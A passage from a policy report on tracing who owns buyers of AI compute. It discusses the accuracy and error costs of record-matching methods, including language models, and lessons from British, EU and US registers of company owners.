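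An exact link requires both files to contain the same kind of number, copied correctly. The Statistical Society of Canada points out that a single miscoded value can break the link even when everything else agrees. Zhong Lun notes that companies in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan have no Unified Social Credit Code, so Sorrel, the invented group from Macau, would need another identifier. A number also identifies only one company. If an owner sets up a new company, it gets a new number, and the old number doesn't show that the two companies are connected.

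Probabilistic matching, the scoring method of Fellegi and Sunter, works without a shared number but needs several fields that don't largely repeat one another. For example, comparing cities adds little if the software has already compared postcodes. *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, from Splink, says the software isn't meant for a table with only a column of company names, so it would be unsuitable for matching California's SB 53 filings on the developer's name alone. Splink can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute, according to its *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage*.

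Language models can read two whole records and judge whether they conflict. Smith and colleagues tested several on pairs of records that analysts had judged, and the best made far fewer mistakes than OpenSanctions' older scoring software. For example, two men on a Pakistani list of banned persons have the same name and country, and the older software gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1, but their identity numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people.

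The models had most trouble when one name was in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic or Arabic script. They also sometimes rejected a true match because of a small error in a date. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) found that abbreviations in Portuguese company names caused difficulty. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Language models are much slower than scoring software. One small model in the comparison by Smith and colleagues took about 25 seconds per pair, so a single copy would need over a year to judge Gupta's 1.5 million pairs. An office could run many copies, or use the model only on doubtful pairs. Using a commercial model might also mean sending confidential filings to a company in the registry. The office could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, and one that Smith and colleagues tested was nearly as accurate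 as the best commercial model.

Smith and colleagues left deliberate evasion out of their tests. They instructed the models to treat two records as the same party unless they found a contradiction, so a company could evade matching by supplying a false founding date and a new address that contradicted its other record.

| Method | What it needs | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching on a registration number | The same type of number in both files, copied correctly | Typing errors, companies outside the numbering system, newly formed companies |
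| Probabilistic matching | Several fields that don't repeat one another, and estimates of m and u | Records with little more than a name, sister companies, deliberate changes |
| Language model | Detailed records, more computing time, and pairs judged by people to test it | Names in different scripts, abbreviations, false details |

An office could use all three methods in turn. It would match on registration numbers where both files had them and score the remaining pairs. A language model could then sort the doubtful pairs and record its reasons, so that a person could check them before anyone contacted the company.

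## How often are matches wrong, and what do the errors cost?

An office that matched records by number, by score and by language model would still make mistakes. Its accuracy can be measured by precision, the share of declared matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches that it finds. Accepting weaker resemblances usually raises recall and lowers precision. Measuring either requires knowing which records really belong together, and researchers have established this with varying care.

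### Measured error rates

Some of the best results come from census work. After the 2021 census of England and Wales, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed sample areas to find out how many people the census had missed. It matched the people in the survey to their census records with precision and recall both at 99.96 percent.

ONS staff checked these figures by hand. They found one mistake among 20,000 of the matches that software had made, and 13 among 2,000 of the harder matches, which people had made. They also searched the census for 800 people from the survey who had no match and found 12, which suggests that the matching had missed about 184 people in all, compared with the 448,000 it had matched.

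On data from the 2011 census, ONS's improved automatic methods found 90 percent of the true matches, against a target of 99.75 percent. So for 2021 it employed 50 people to judge doubtful pairs. They judged each pair twice, and a third time if the first two decisions differed. The records were also easier to match because the survey began only eight weeks after the census and few people had a reason to disguise their names or dates of birth.

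*Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data* describes a harder task, matching the census to an index built from administrative records. For the part that people checked closely, it estimates precision at 99.4 to 99.7 percent and recall at just over 99 percent. Those figures are still excellent, but the rate of false matches is around ten times higher.

For companies, the most thorough work comes from Germany's central bank. Gábor-Tóth, Schild and Walter (2023), in *Linking Deutsche Bundesbank Company Data*, joined nine databases of German companies, some from outside the bank. They checked a random sample of 1,000 matches and found fewer than ten wrong, so precision was above 99 percent.

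But most of those matches were easy because the two records had the same identifying number, or the same name and municipality after cleaning. The team's scoring model produced only 291,665 of some 17.7 million matches, or about 2 percent. A random sample of 1,000 matches would include about 20 from the model, so nearly half of those could be wrong without bringing overall precision below 99 percent. The team published a curve of the precision and recall its model could reach, but no single recall figure for the finished links.

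Matching on names alone works much less well. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) tests a method that groups Swiss company records by name, and checks about a million of them against official company numbers. The method found 42 percent of the true matches (recall), and only 73 percent of the pairs it joined were correct (precision), even though its designers had chosen a strict rule to avoid false matches.

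Language models do better when they have more than a name. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, the older OpenSanctions software found 99.4 percent of true matches, but its precision was only 84.5 percent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, found 99.1 percent with 98.8 percent precision. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.5 had slightly higher precision but missed 8 percent of the true matches. OpenSanctions' own analysts decided which matches were true, sometimes with incomplete evidence, so a few of the models' apparent errors may be the analysts' mistakes.

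Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested language models on organisation names and street addresses from US sanctions lists. Compared with the best conventional text-matching method, the models made 92 percent fewer false matches and found 11 percent more true ones. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, at almost half a second per comparison. Sending the models only the uncertain pairs took 45 percent less time and was just as accurate.

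| Records | How researchers established the truth | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2021 census and its follow-up survey | Staff checked samples of matches and searched for missed ones | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| German company databases | The team checked 1,000 matches | Above 99% | No single figure |
| Swiss company register, names only | Official company numbers | 73% | 42% |
| Sanctions and related lists, older software | Analysts' decisions | 84.5% | 99.4% |
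| Sanctions and related lists, GPT-4o | Analysts' decisions | 98.8% | 99.1% |

### Errors that start in the source data

Better matching software can't correct a false filing. If the lawyer who holds Osier's shares claims to be its beneficial owner, an official could match every record correctly and still not find Vera Lind.

Honest mistakes in the data also cause matching errors. In an earlier version of the German work, badly formatted borrower numbers affected up to about 1 percent of the entries in one database, so the matching software missed true matches. Gábor-Tóth and colleagues had also used shared numbers to decide which pairs were true matches, so the same fault made some of the answers in their test wrong. Separately, when the software that located addresses was given only "Frankfurt", it chose the first city of that name on its list, Frankfurt an der Oder, instead of the much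 larger Frankfurt am Main.

Missing numbers are a bigger problem than mistyped ones for an office that hopes to match records by number. The German trade-register number appeared in 94 percent of the records in one of the bank's databases but only 7 percent in another. The team's companion report, *Understanding Overlaps between Different Company Data* (2023), adds that many entries in one database had no confirmed identifier because the bank could not tell whether the company was already there. As a result, nobody could tell how many different companies the full set of loan records contained.

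A registry may also introduce errors when it extracts data from documents. OpenSanctions' *Here’s everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* warns that a language model can distort the meaning of a text, for instance by leaving out a name or labelling the wrong person as a risk. OpenSanctions' analysts therefore review everything a model extracts before adding it to a dataset. An AI registry would need a similar check if it used models to read shareholder agreements or cloud contracts.

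### Why real results would be worse than test results

Most pairs of records that an official compares belong to different companies, but test sets often contain a large share of true matches. In the OpenSanctions data, 77 percent of the pairs are true matches. Software added a third of all pairs after an analyst matched two people or organisations, and all of these count as true matches. A program that accepted every pair would therefore score 77 percent precision and 100 percent recall.

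True matches are also common in other tests. Half of Allen and Hatfield's pairs are true matches. The German team removed many non-matches from its training and test data, which raised the share of true matches to 37 percent. In one test in *Fast Record Linkage for Company Entities* (2019), every company was in both databases. The software therefore never had to recognise that a company had no match, but most compute customers would have no match on a blacklist.

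Precision can fall sharply when true matches are rare. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4 percent of the OpenSanctions pairs that belonged to different parties. Those pairs were difficult because the search that produced them had already discarded the obvious non-matches. In 1,000 pairs with the test's mix of matches and non-matches, the model would find about 762 true matches and accept nine false ones. If only ten of the 1,000 were true matches, then with the same error rates it would find nearly all ten and accept about 39 false ones. Its precision would fall from 99 percent to about 20 percent.

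Fellegi and Sunter's older scoring method has the same weakness. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) tested it and found that it worked very well when two files had many people in common, but that its precision fell as the overlap shrank.

Tests also include few examples of deliberate evasion. Allen and Hatfield asked GPT-4o to write small, plausible variations on real names, such as "Int'l" for "International". A buyer evading a blacklist would be more likely to choose an entirely new name. In *Towards a Controllable and Realistic Entity Matching Benchmark*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests often leave out the codenames and difficult aliases found in real company data.

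An average recall figure can hide how often an office misses owners who try to avoid detection. Suppose 40 of 50 restricted owners make no effort to hide, and the office finds 99 percent of them. The other ten change their details, and it finds 30 percent of them. Overall recall is about 85 percent, even though the office missed seven of the ten owners who tried to hide.

Such an owner can also try again with a new company. If each company has a 90 percent chance of being caught, and the attempts are independent, an owner who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through.

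### A few restricted owners among many customers

Suppose chip sellers and compute providers have 100,000 customers, and 50 of them have an owner whom the law restricts. An office with 90 percent recall will find 45 of the 50. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other customers, it will produce about 1,000 false alerts:

50 × 0.90 = 45 true alerts

99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

45 ÷ 1,045 ≈ 4 percent of alerts are right

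The office correctly cleared 99 percent of the innocent customers, but about 24 of every 25 alerts it issues are wrong. It could raise the share of correct alerts by making fewer false matches or by checking a smaller group in which restricted owners are more common.

| Customers | Restricted owners | Innocent customers wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
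|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 1% | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 1% | 45 | About 20 | 70% |

The last row assumes that all 50 restricted owners own large compute customers. Some might rent less, or split their rentals, to stay out of that group. Even so, a registry of a few thousand large customers could use matching software that would overwhelm a registry of all server buyers with false matches.

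The tests of language models measured the false-match rate for pairs, which is also different from the rate for customers. An office that compared each customer with 1,000 restricted companies would have 1,000 chances to wrongly flag that customer. To flag no more than 1 percent of innocent customers, it could wrongly match only about one pair in 100,000. Registration numbers and dates of incorporation help because they can rule out most companies that merely have similar names.

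### Errors along a chain

Finding an owner usually takes several matches. To get from Quillon's model to Lind, an official would have to match the developer's filing to Quillon's entry in the company register, then find Osier's entry, the record of the nominee arrangement, and finally the right Vera Lind. If the official finds each of these four links 95 percent of the time, the whole chain is complete in about 81 percent of cases:

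0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

At 90 percent per link, the figure is 66 percent. At 99 percent it is 96 percent.

This assumes that failures at different links are independent. They may occur together, because a company that has changed its name is hard to find in every register. The share of complete chains would be 95 percent if all the failures fell on the same chains, and 80 percent if no chain had more than one. The estimate of 81 percent is therefore close to the worst case for a given average success rate per link, but that average could be much lower for owners who are hiding.

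A second route to the owner would help. Suppose payment records gave the official another chain of four links, also complete 81 percent of the time, and the two chains failed independently. At least one chain would then be complete in about 97 percent of cases.

Longer chains of links are also more likely to contain a false match. If 99 percent of the links an official accepts are right, about 4 percent of four-link chains contain at least one wrong link and may lead to an unrelated person or company. Officials should therefore keep the evidence for each link, so that someone can find and correct a mistake without starting again.

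### Who pays for each kind of error

A false match harms the customer most. If a cloud company wrongly links a start-up to a blacklisted group, the start-up may lose its computing power during a training run, then have to pay lawyers to prove that it is a different company. The provider loses the sale, and officials spend time on the case. Allen and Hatfield note that in banking, false matches slow down payments and create manual work. A linked registry could make the harm worse, because every provider might see the same false match, leaving the customer unable to simply switch to another one.

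A missed match hides a buyer, so the seller may profit from the sale while the public bears the risk of what the buyer does with the chips. The seller may also face a penalty if the authorities discover the sale. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to avoid missed matches and only a weak one to avoid refusing innocent customers, especially small ones. For example, members of the US-China Business Council stopped selling even harmless goods to customers whose owners they could not identify.

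With 1,000 false alerts and 45 true ones, automatically refusing everyone flagged would turn away about 22 innocent customers for each restricted buyer stopped. That might be acceptable if the worst a buyer could do were very serious and a refusal did little harm, but it would be hard to defend for a customer renting a few hundred chips. Asking each flagged customer for a registration number and a list of owners would do much less harm, and would resolve many of the false alerts.

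### Names that software handles badly

Matching errors are more common for some names than for others. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 12,200 fictional bank customer records, 1,200 of which described people on the British or EU sanctions lists, with their details written in various ways. A conventional name search found every listed person whose name was written exactly as on the list. It found 90.5 percent of those with Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling, and only 69 percent of those with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding a language-based search raised the last figure to 74 percent.

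Language models then judged the alerts and wrongly cleared about 2 percent of the listed people, far fewer than the search missed. Out of 1,000 listed people with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, the conventional search would miss 310 before any model or person saw them. A model that cleared 2 percent of the rest would miss about 14 more. An office that improved only its final decisions would still miss most of these people.

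Lowering the threshold for these names would find some of the people the search missed but also flag more innocent people with similar names. A community whose names the software handles badly can therefore have more missed matches, more false alerts or both. A better remedy is to search in the original script and test the threshold separately for each language. Huyut cites work by Gopal and colleagues on Indian scripts. In that work, language models still ranked true matches well above false ones but rejected many true matches, and a badly placed threshold explained much of the gap.

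Census data show a similar pattern, although the cause is less certain. ONS (2023) found that fewer than 1 percent of people in its sample areas did not link to administrative records. People born outside the UK made up 52 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of everyone in the study. Some had probably just arrived and were not yet in the records, so their lack of a link was not an error. Others were American military personnel and their families, who use separate schools and health services.

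Manual matching reduced this kind of bias when ONS matched the census to its follow-up survey. The manual matches came more often from areas where census-takers struggle to reach everyone, and ONS saw similar differences by ethnicity. Without those matches, the people left out would have differed more from the rest of the population.

### Review, appeals and audits

Human review can remove false alerts, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,045 alerts and correctly decides 95 percent of the true ones and 95 percent of the false ones. About 43 restricted customers and 50 innocent ones would remain on the list, so more than half of the customers facing refusal would still be innocent.

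Asking for a third decision when two disagree, as ONS does, would reduce errors considerably. If reviewers erred independently, the error rate would fall from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent, leaving about 45 restricted customers and seven innocent ones. Real reviewers would not do quite so well, because when one person misjudges a pair, others are likely to misjudge it too.

Software can do some of this work. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system in which one language model judges a pair and another looks for reasons to distrust the decision. If they disagree, the pair goes to a person. This system cannot catch mistakes that both models make. In Huyut's study, one model wrongly cleared 24 listed people, and in 17 of those cases its own assessment of the name and date of birth pointed to a match. A short program that sends every such contradiction to a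 reviewer would have caught those 17 errors.

Customers who are still on the list need a way to challenge the decision. An EU regulation on money laundering, which applies from July 2027, offers a model. Huyut explains that it allows banks and other covered firms to refuse a customer by an automated process only with "meaningful human intervention". The customer can also demand an explanation and contest the decision. A developer refused by a chip seller would need a similar right in export law or in the law that created the registry. The explanation should at least identify the company or person to whom the office matched the customer, since an innocent customer can't otherwise prove that the match is wrong. It need not reveal every detail the software compared, because that would help a guilty customer choose what to change next time.

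Appeals reveal only false matches, because nobody complains about a missed one. The office would have to look for missed matches itself, but the census method of searching a random sample would work poorly when restricted owners are so rare. In the example with 100,000 customers, the office misses five restricted owners among the nearly 99,000 customers it has cleared. A random sample of 800 would have about a 4 percent chance of including any of them.

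An auditor could instead enter test customers whose owners are already known, as Huyut did with people. Some should have plain records, and others new names, translated names, nominees or several companies between the customer and the owner. The auditor could then publish the share found in each group, by language and country, and the share of innocent test customers flagged.

Publishing the test data where possible would let others check the auditor's work. In Huyut's study, a programming mistake gave 21 of the listed customers dates of birth that the bank's policy treated as a conflict. A simple date rule correctly cleared the ones that the conventional search had flagged, but the test counted each of them as a missed match, so the language models looked about as safe as the rule. Huyut noticed the mistake because the rule should not have missed anyone. Without those 21 customers, the rule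 missed nobody among the alerts from the conventional search, and the models missed 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

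## What did Britain learn from its register of company owners?

Even an office that matched records without error would depend on what companies told it about their owners. Britain has collected this information from almost every British company since 2016. It began with a free public register and very few checks, then added a second register for foreign companies that own British property, powers to question filings, and identity checks. Researchers and officials have measured the results, so anyone designing a registry of compute buyers can see which choices worked.

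### A register that took companies at their word

British law calls beneficial owners "people with significant control". A person qualifies if they hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, have the right to appoint or remove most of its directors, or otherwise exercise significant influence or control, for example through a trust. Companies listed on the main stock exchanges were exempt because they already had to follow other disclosure rules.

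From 30 June 2016, companies had to send these names to Companies House, the national company registrar. At first they only had to report changes once a year, but in June 2017 the government changed the deadline to 28 days after a change. However, Companies House had a legal duty to accept filings in good faith, so a company could name the wrong person, or nobody, without having to prove anything.

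The register did well at getting companies to file. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), the number of companies with no current ownership information on file fell from 226,445 in July 2017 to 25,133 in January 2019. The compliance rate was 99.27 percent in December 2018. By then, courts had begun to convict companies and directors for failing to report an owner, though the fines were typically only £300 to £500.

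The 99 percent rate shows only that companies filed something. The department also commissioned a survey that asked 500 companies how many people with significant control they had, and compared the answers with the register. The numbers matched for 67 percent of those that answered. Some of the others may have misunderstood the question or changed owners recently, so the survey doesn't show that a third of the filings were false. But the gap between 99 percent and 67 percent is a good reason for a compute registry to start checking a random sample of its filings against shareholder agreements and company charters in its first year. Otherwise it could report near-perfect compliance without knowing how many of the names were right.

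### What the audits found

In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK analysed more than 10 million company records, using ownership data from 1 March that year. They looked for filings that might conceal an owner, such as those that named a foreign company as the owner. A company may name another company as its owner only if that company discloses its own owners on the British register or is listed on a recognised stock exchange.

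| What the company had filed | Companies | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has no registrable owner | 335,010 | It has five or more shareholders, none with over 25 percent |
| Its owner is a foreign company from a country without a recognised exchange | 10,150 | It misunderstood the rule |
| Its owner also controls more than 100 other companies | Over 9,000 | An agent owns ready-made companies until customers buy them |
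| It belongs to a circle of companies that control one another | 328 | It made a mistake, since British law prohibits circular shareholding |

The audit could not determine how many of these filings were dishonest. One company had declared that it had no registrable owner, although Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, and his wife each held more than 25 percent of it. Hunt's spokesman blamed an accountant's mistake. At a business centre in Leeds, 95 percent of the 1,157 registered companies made the same declaration, and a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was a director of 761 of them. The declarations in both cases looked the same on the register, and Companies House had not questioned them.

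One empty entry can also hide the owners of many companies. Global Witness found another 46,042 companies whose chains of control ended at a company that claimed to have no owner. If Osier, the invented holding company, made that claim, an official could not trace the ownership of Quillon or Fennel past Osier, even if both had filed correctly.

The register contained a few owners with impossible dates of birth, including one in the future, and many spellings of the same country. Companies House responded by adding age prompts and replacing free text with menus. Software could just as easily reject a circle of owners or an ineligible foreign company at filing, but it can't detect a lie that is plausible.

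In early 2018 Companies House wrote to over 3,000 companies that might have wrongly named another company as their owner. More than 70 percent changed their records and 5 percent confirmed that they were right, which left about a quarter for staff to pursue. Companies House already suspected these entries, so the results don't show the error rate of the whole register. They suggest that many wrong entries came from confusion, and that a registry of compute buyers could correct many of its own errors cheaply by asking companies to check their entries.

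When Global Witness repeated its audit in 2019, the number of companies naming an ineligible foreign owner had fallen to 8,872, but the number in circular ownership structures had risen to 487. The group's article *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* blamed Companies House's lack of powers and resources.

Global Witness also had trouble working out which companies each person controlled. The register published each owner's month and year of birth but no personal number, and owners often gave different addresses for different companies. Police and other users told the government's researchers that a unique number for each person would help. Including such a number in a compute registry's first form would be far easier than matching years of old entries later.

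Anyone could download the whole British register for free, which allowed volunteers to audit it. A compute registry would probably be confidential, as some ownership registers in Europe have become since courts limited public access, so the government would have to pay for its own audits. Officials may also forget about information that the public cannot see. By the end of 2018, Companies House had agreed to hide some or all of the details of 474 people from the public or from credit agencies, while keeping them available to the police. No police force or other body had asked for any of these details. The department said this was because they did not know that Companies House held the information and could share it.

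### Powers to question a filing

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act of 2023 made Companies House more than a passive recipient of filings. Companies House's plan for implementing the law, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024), lists new objectives, including keeping the register accurate and preventing companies from acting unlawfully. From 4 March 2024, staff could query or reject suspicious filings, remove false information already on the register, and share data with the police and other departments.

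These queries and removals affected 100,400 companies in the first year, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *ECCTA continues apace* (2025). The trade news site Credit Connect (2026) reported that Companies House had removed 151,000 company addresses by June 2026. Removing a false address helps a householder whose home a stranger has used to register a company, but it doesn't identify the stranger.

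Companies House has also begun to use other organisations' records. In September 2026, it joined the National Fraud Database (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database*). Comparing a new filing with known frauds can expose a lie that looks plausible on the form.

Companies House gained the powers to question filings and remove bad information almost eight years after the register opened, when it already held millions of unchecked entries. It is removing bad information in order of priority and expects the work to take several more years. A registry of a few thousand large compute customers could avoid a similar backlog if its staff had the same powers from the start and questioned doubtful filings as they arrived.

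### Identity checks

Since 18 November 2025, directors and beneficial owners have also had to prove their identity, either online through a government service or through an authorised professional, such as an accountant or solicitor. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that each person then receives a personal code and enters it for every position they hold. If the date of birth or another detail linked to the code doesn't match the register, the system can't connect the code to the person's entry until someone corrects the mistake.

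The code lets Companies House reliably link one person's companies, which Global Witness could not do in 2018. If a lawyer acts as a nominee for 200 companies under one code, staff no longer have to guess whether 200 similar names refer to the same person.

Existing companies had a year to comply. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), published on the first anniversary, gives these results:

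- around 90 percent of live companies had complied;
- people had verified more than 12 million appointments;
- the checks had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data;
- staff had identified 14,000 inaccurate addresses for beneficial owners.

The 12 million are positions, and one person may hold several of them, as a director of several companies and an owner of some. According to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026), the exact compliance rate on 11 November was 88.1 percent. Another 11.4 percent of companies were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, a category that seems broad enough to include companies that have received only a reminder. Companies House wants every company to be in one of these two groups by the end of March 2027.

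The corrections amount to about one for every 160 verified appointments. This suggests that most names and dates of birth were recorded correctly, but none of the four figures measures how many people turned out not to own the company they had claimed.

The check proves that the named person exists and is the one using the code, but not that this person is the real owner. If Osier were a British company, the lawyer who holds its shares for Vera Lind could register as its beneficial owner and pass the check with a genuine passport. The register would then show a verified owner, and an official might trust the false entry more than if it were unverified.

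The check is still worth having because it makes invented people and stolen identities much harder to use. It also means that anyone falsely registered as an owner is a real person whom investigators can question and prosecutors can charge, a risk that a nominee may hesitate to take for a small fee. But to trace ownership from the lawyer to Lind, a compute registry would need other evidence, such as who paid for the shares, who can replace the directors and who receives the profits.

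### When the check happens

The law treats directors more strictly than owners. Nobody can set up a company until its directors have verified their identity, but its beneficial owners have 14 days afterwards to verify theirs. That delay matters far more for a compute customer than for most small businesses, because in two weeks Quillon could almost reach the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A compute registry should therefore require owners to verify their identity before the provider switches on the chips.

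An existing company can't file its annual statement until all its directors have verified their identity, so a late statement may point to a director who can't or won't verify. Shareflo, a commercial firm, analysed more than 3 million active private companies in *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*. It found 52,397 companies whose statements were well overdue on 1 September 2026 and had not been similarly late a year earlier. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had filed. Of the 38,996 that hadn't, 33,675 had at least one director with no sign of having verified anywhere.

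Shareflo suggests that many of these 33,675 companies may have fraudulent directors. But some directors may instead have died, moved abroad, abandoned the business or ignored their mail, and the firm's data can't distinguish these cases from fraud. The list is therefore more useful for starting investigations than for estimating fraud. Hadfield and colleagues hoped that an AI registry would produce this kind of list.

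The Insolvency Service's first convictions for these offences led to small fines. On 16 September 2026 a London court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One of the three had verified his own identity but had let an unverified colleague continue as a director. That colleague completed the check about nine months late, shortly before the hearing. Prosecution may have prompted her to comply, but fines of this size would be too small to deter a company renting thousands of AI chips. Making people responsible for a colleague's failure to verify might work better in the compute market, since a provider's managers could be liable for serving a customer they knew to be unverified.

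### Foreign companies that own British property

A foreign company can own a London office block without registering as a British company, so its owners did not have to appear on the 2016 register. Parliament closed part of this gap in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, when ministers wanted to find property belonging to people under sanctions. Foreign companies that own British land must now give Companies House the names of their beneficial owners for the Register of Overseas Entities. Those that already owned property had until 31 January 2023 to do so.

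Britain's records of company-owned property are its closest counterpart to a registry of compute buyers. HM Land Registry records which company owns a property and Companies House records who owns the company, so an official has to combine the two registers to trace a property to a person. Tracing a stock of AI chips to its owner would take the same two steps.

*Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) combined the two registers for England and Wales as they stood on 1 August 2023. Foreign companies held 152,000 properties. For 109,000 of them, or 71 percent, essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or not public.

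That figure includes companies that broke the law, owners whom the law did not require anyone to name, and trust details that the government held but kept confidential. Ministers argued that the register was meant to identify the owners of the foreign companies, not everyone who benefits from the land, and that only officials should see trust details. Advani and colleagues calculated that even on that view, the government lacked essential information for about 31 percent of the properties. The 31 percent figure is the better guide for a confidential compute registry, because its officials could see everything in it.

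### How many companies had failed to register?

The two registers shared no identifying number, so the researchers had to match companies by name. They found no match for 5,500 of the foreign companies that owned property. Some had broken the law, and others had registered under a slightly different name.

To separate them, the team took a random sample of 100 unmatched companies and searched for each by hand. They found 13 of them, which implied that the software had missed about 700 matches in all, with a range of 400 to 1,100. Another 300 companies were exempt because they had bought their property before 1999, and up to 800 might already have sold it. After subtracting the highest of these estimates, the team concluded that at least 3,400 companies, or 12 percent of all foreign owners, had failed to register. With the lowest estimates, the total was 4,900, or 17 percent.

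Without the hand search, an official might have accused hundreds of law-abiding companies. The bill that became the 2023 Act addressed this problem by requiring foreign companies to report the title number of each property they own. HM Land Registry already uses those numbers, so Companies House could match the records exactly. The equivalent for compute would be to include a number for each data centre, and perhaps the chips' serial numbers, on both the sale record and the ownership filing.

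### Asking about the wrong owner

Trusts accounted for many of the gaps. At least 27 percent of the registered foreign companies, with 69,000 properties between them, were part of a trust structure. In some cases the foreign company was the trustee and held the property for someone else. The company had to report who owned it, so the register might list the shareholders of a professional trust firm, who had no stake in the building. Advani and colleagues considered such an entry worse than a blank one because it looked complete.

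The government changed the rules on 4 March 2024. Until then, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains, a foreign company had to disclose its beneficial owner but not the property's ultimate owner.

The same mistake would be easy to make with compute. A company may buy chips on behalf of a client, or own a data centre used by a single tenant, as the Hyperion venture does for Meta. If a form covered only the buyer's shareholders, it could be filled in accurately and still omit the user. Buyers should also have to state whether they are acting for anyone else, and for whom.

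Advani and colleagues also wanted to lower the ownership threshold for registration from 25 to 5 percent, so that five people on a sanctions list could no longer each own a fifth of a property company without registering. They proposed that owners report the size of their stakes, which would show officials how much of the company's ownership was still unaccounted for.

### Who checks a claim to have no owner?

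When a foreign company filed, a regulated British professional, such as a solicitor, had to verify details of the company and any owners it named. But if the company claimed to have no registrable owner, the professional did not have to verify that claim. Advani and colleagues cite a review by Kiepe and Townsend, who concluded that the process was effective at checking people's identities but not at checking whether they were owners.

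Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2024) recommends that Companies House report professionals who submit obviously non-compliant filings to their supervisors. It argues that a competent adviser should easily recognise an offshore company that can't legally be a beneficial owner. The threat of losing a licence to practise may worry an adviser more than a small fine worries a foreign client. A compute registry that relied on law firms to check owners would need a similar way to discipline them, and would have to require them to check claims that a company has no beneficial owner.

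Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) examined nearly 100,000 properties in England and Wales and found no human owner on the register for 44 percent of them. The table divides these cases by when the foreign company bought the property.

| What the register shows | Bought by 2022 | Bought in 2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign company has not registered | 9% | 1% | 8% |
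| It claims to have no beneficial owner | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| It names only another foreign company | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| It names only trustees | 22% | 12% | 21% |
| Total without a visible human owner | 45% | 36% | 44% |

The two studies define a hidden owner differently, so the fall from 71 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026 does not measure progress. Tax Policy Associates sees little overall change since the earlier study, apart from a rise in claims to have no owner. Its count also depends on its interpretation of the law, under which trustees should usually name the person whose wishes they follow. Most professional trustees disagree with that interpretation.

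The 44 percent may be too low. The analysis counts an owner as visible if the foreign company names a British company, because that company should name its own owners on the 2016 register. But Tax Policy Associates found a plot in Grimsby whose foreign owners had named a British company that claimed to have no beneficial owner. An AI registry would have the same weakness if it sent officials to a company register that didn't reliably name owners.

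The change in the first two rows matters most for compute. Almost every foreign company that bought property in 2025 registered, probably because their lawyers or lenders insisted. But the share claiming to have no owner was about twice as high as for older purchases. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has encouraged false claims. Alternatively, investment funds, which often have no single large owner, may have made more of the purchases that year.

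Fines have done little to discourage either offence. In the register's first two years, officials issued 444 fines and collected 14. Companies House can now request a restriction on the property's title, which is harder to ignore because it stops the owner from selling or mortgaging the property. A stronger version of this remedy is possible for compute. A chip supplier can withhold the next delivery, and a cloud company can suspend a rental, until the customer provides evidence of who owns it or a shareholder list showing that nobody has to register.

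## Why did the American and European registers shrink?

The United States and the European Union cut back their registers of company owners while Britain was strengthening its own. The US Treasury exempted nearly every company from naming its owners. In the EU, companies still report their owners, but a court ended the public's right to read those filings.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

American companies are formed under state law, and states have generally not asked who owns them. Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill passed over President Trump's veto. The act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's rule defined an owner as someone with substantial control of the company or a stake of at least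 25 percent, the same test that Egan and Heim later recommended for compute customers.

Each company had to give its name, address and tax number, and each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document. An owner could get a personal FinCEN number and use it for several companies, much like the code that British owners now receive. The database was confidential, but police and other officials could search it, and so could banks with a customer's consent.

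The rule covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). Nearly all were small, because the Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation. These included banks, listed companies, most subsidiaries of exempt companies, and any company with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US revenue. Congress was targeting shell companies, which rarely have staff.

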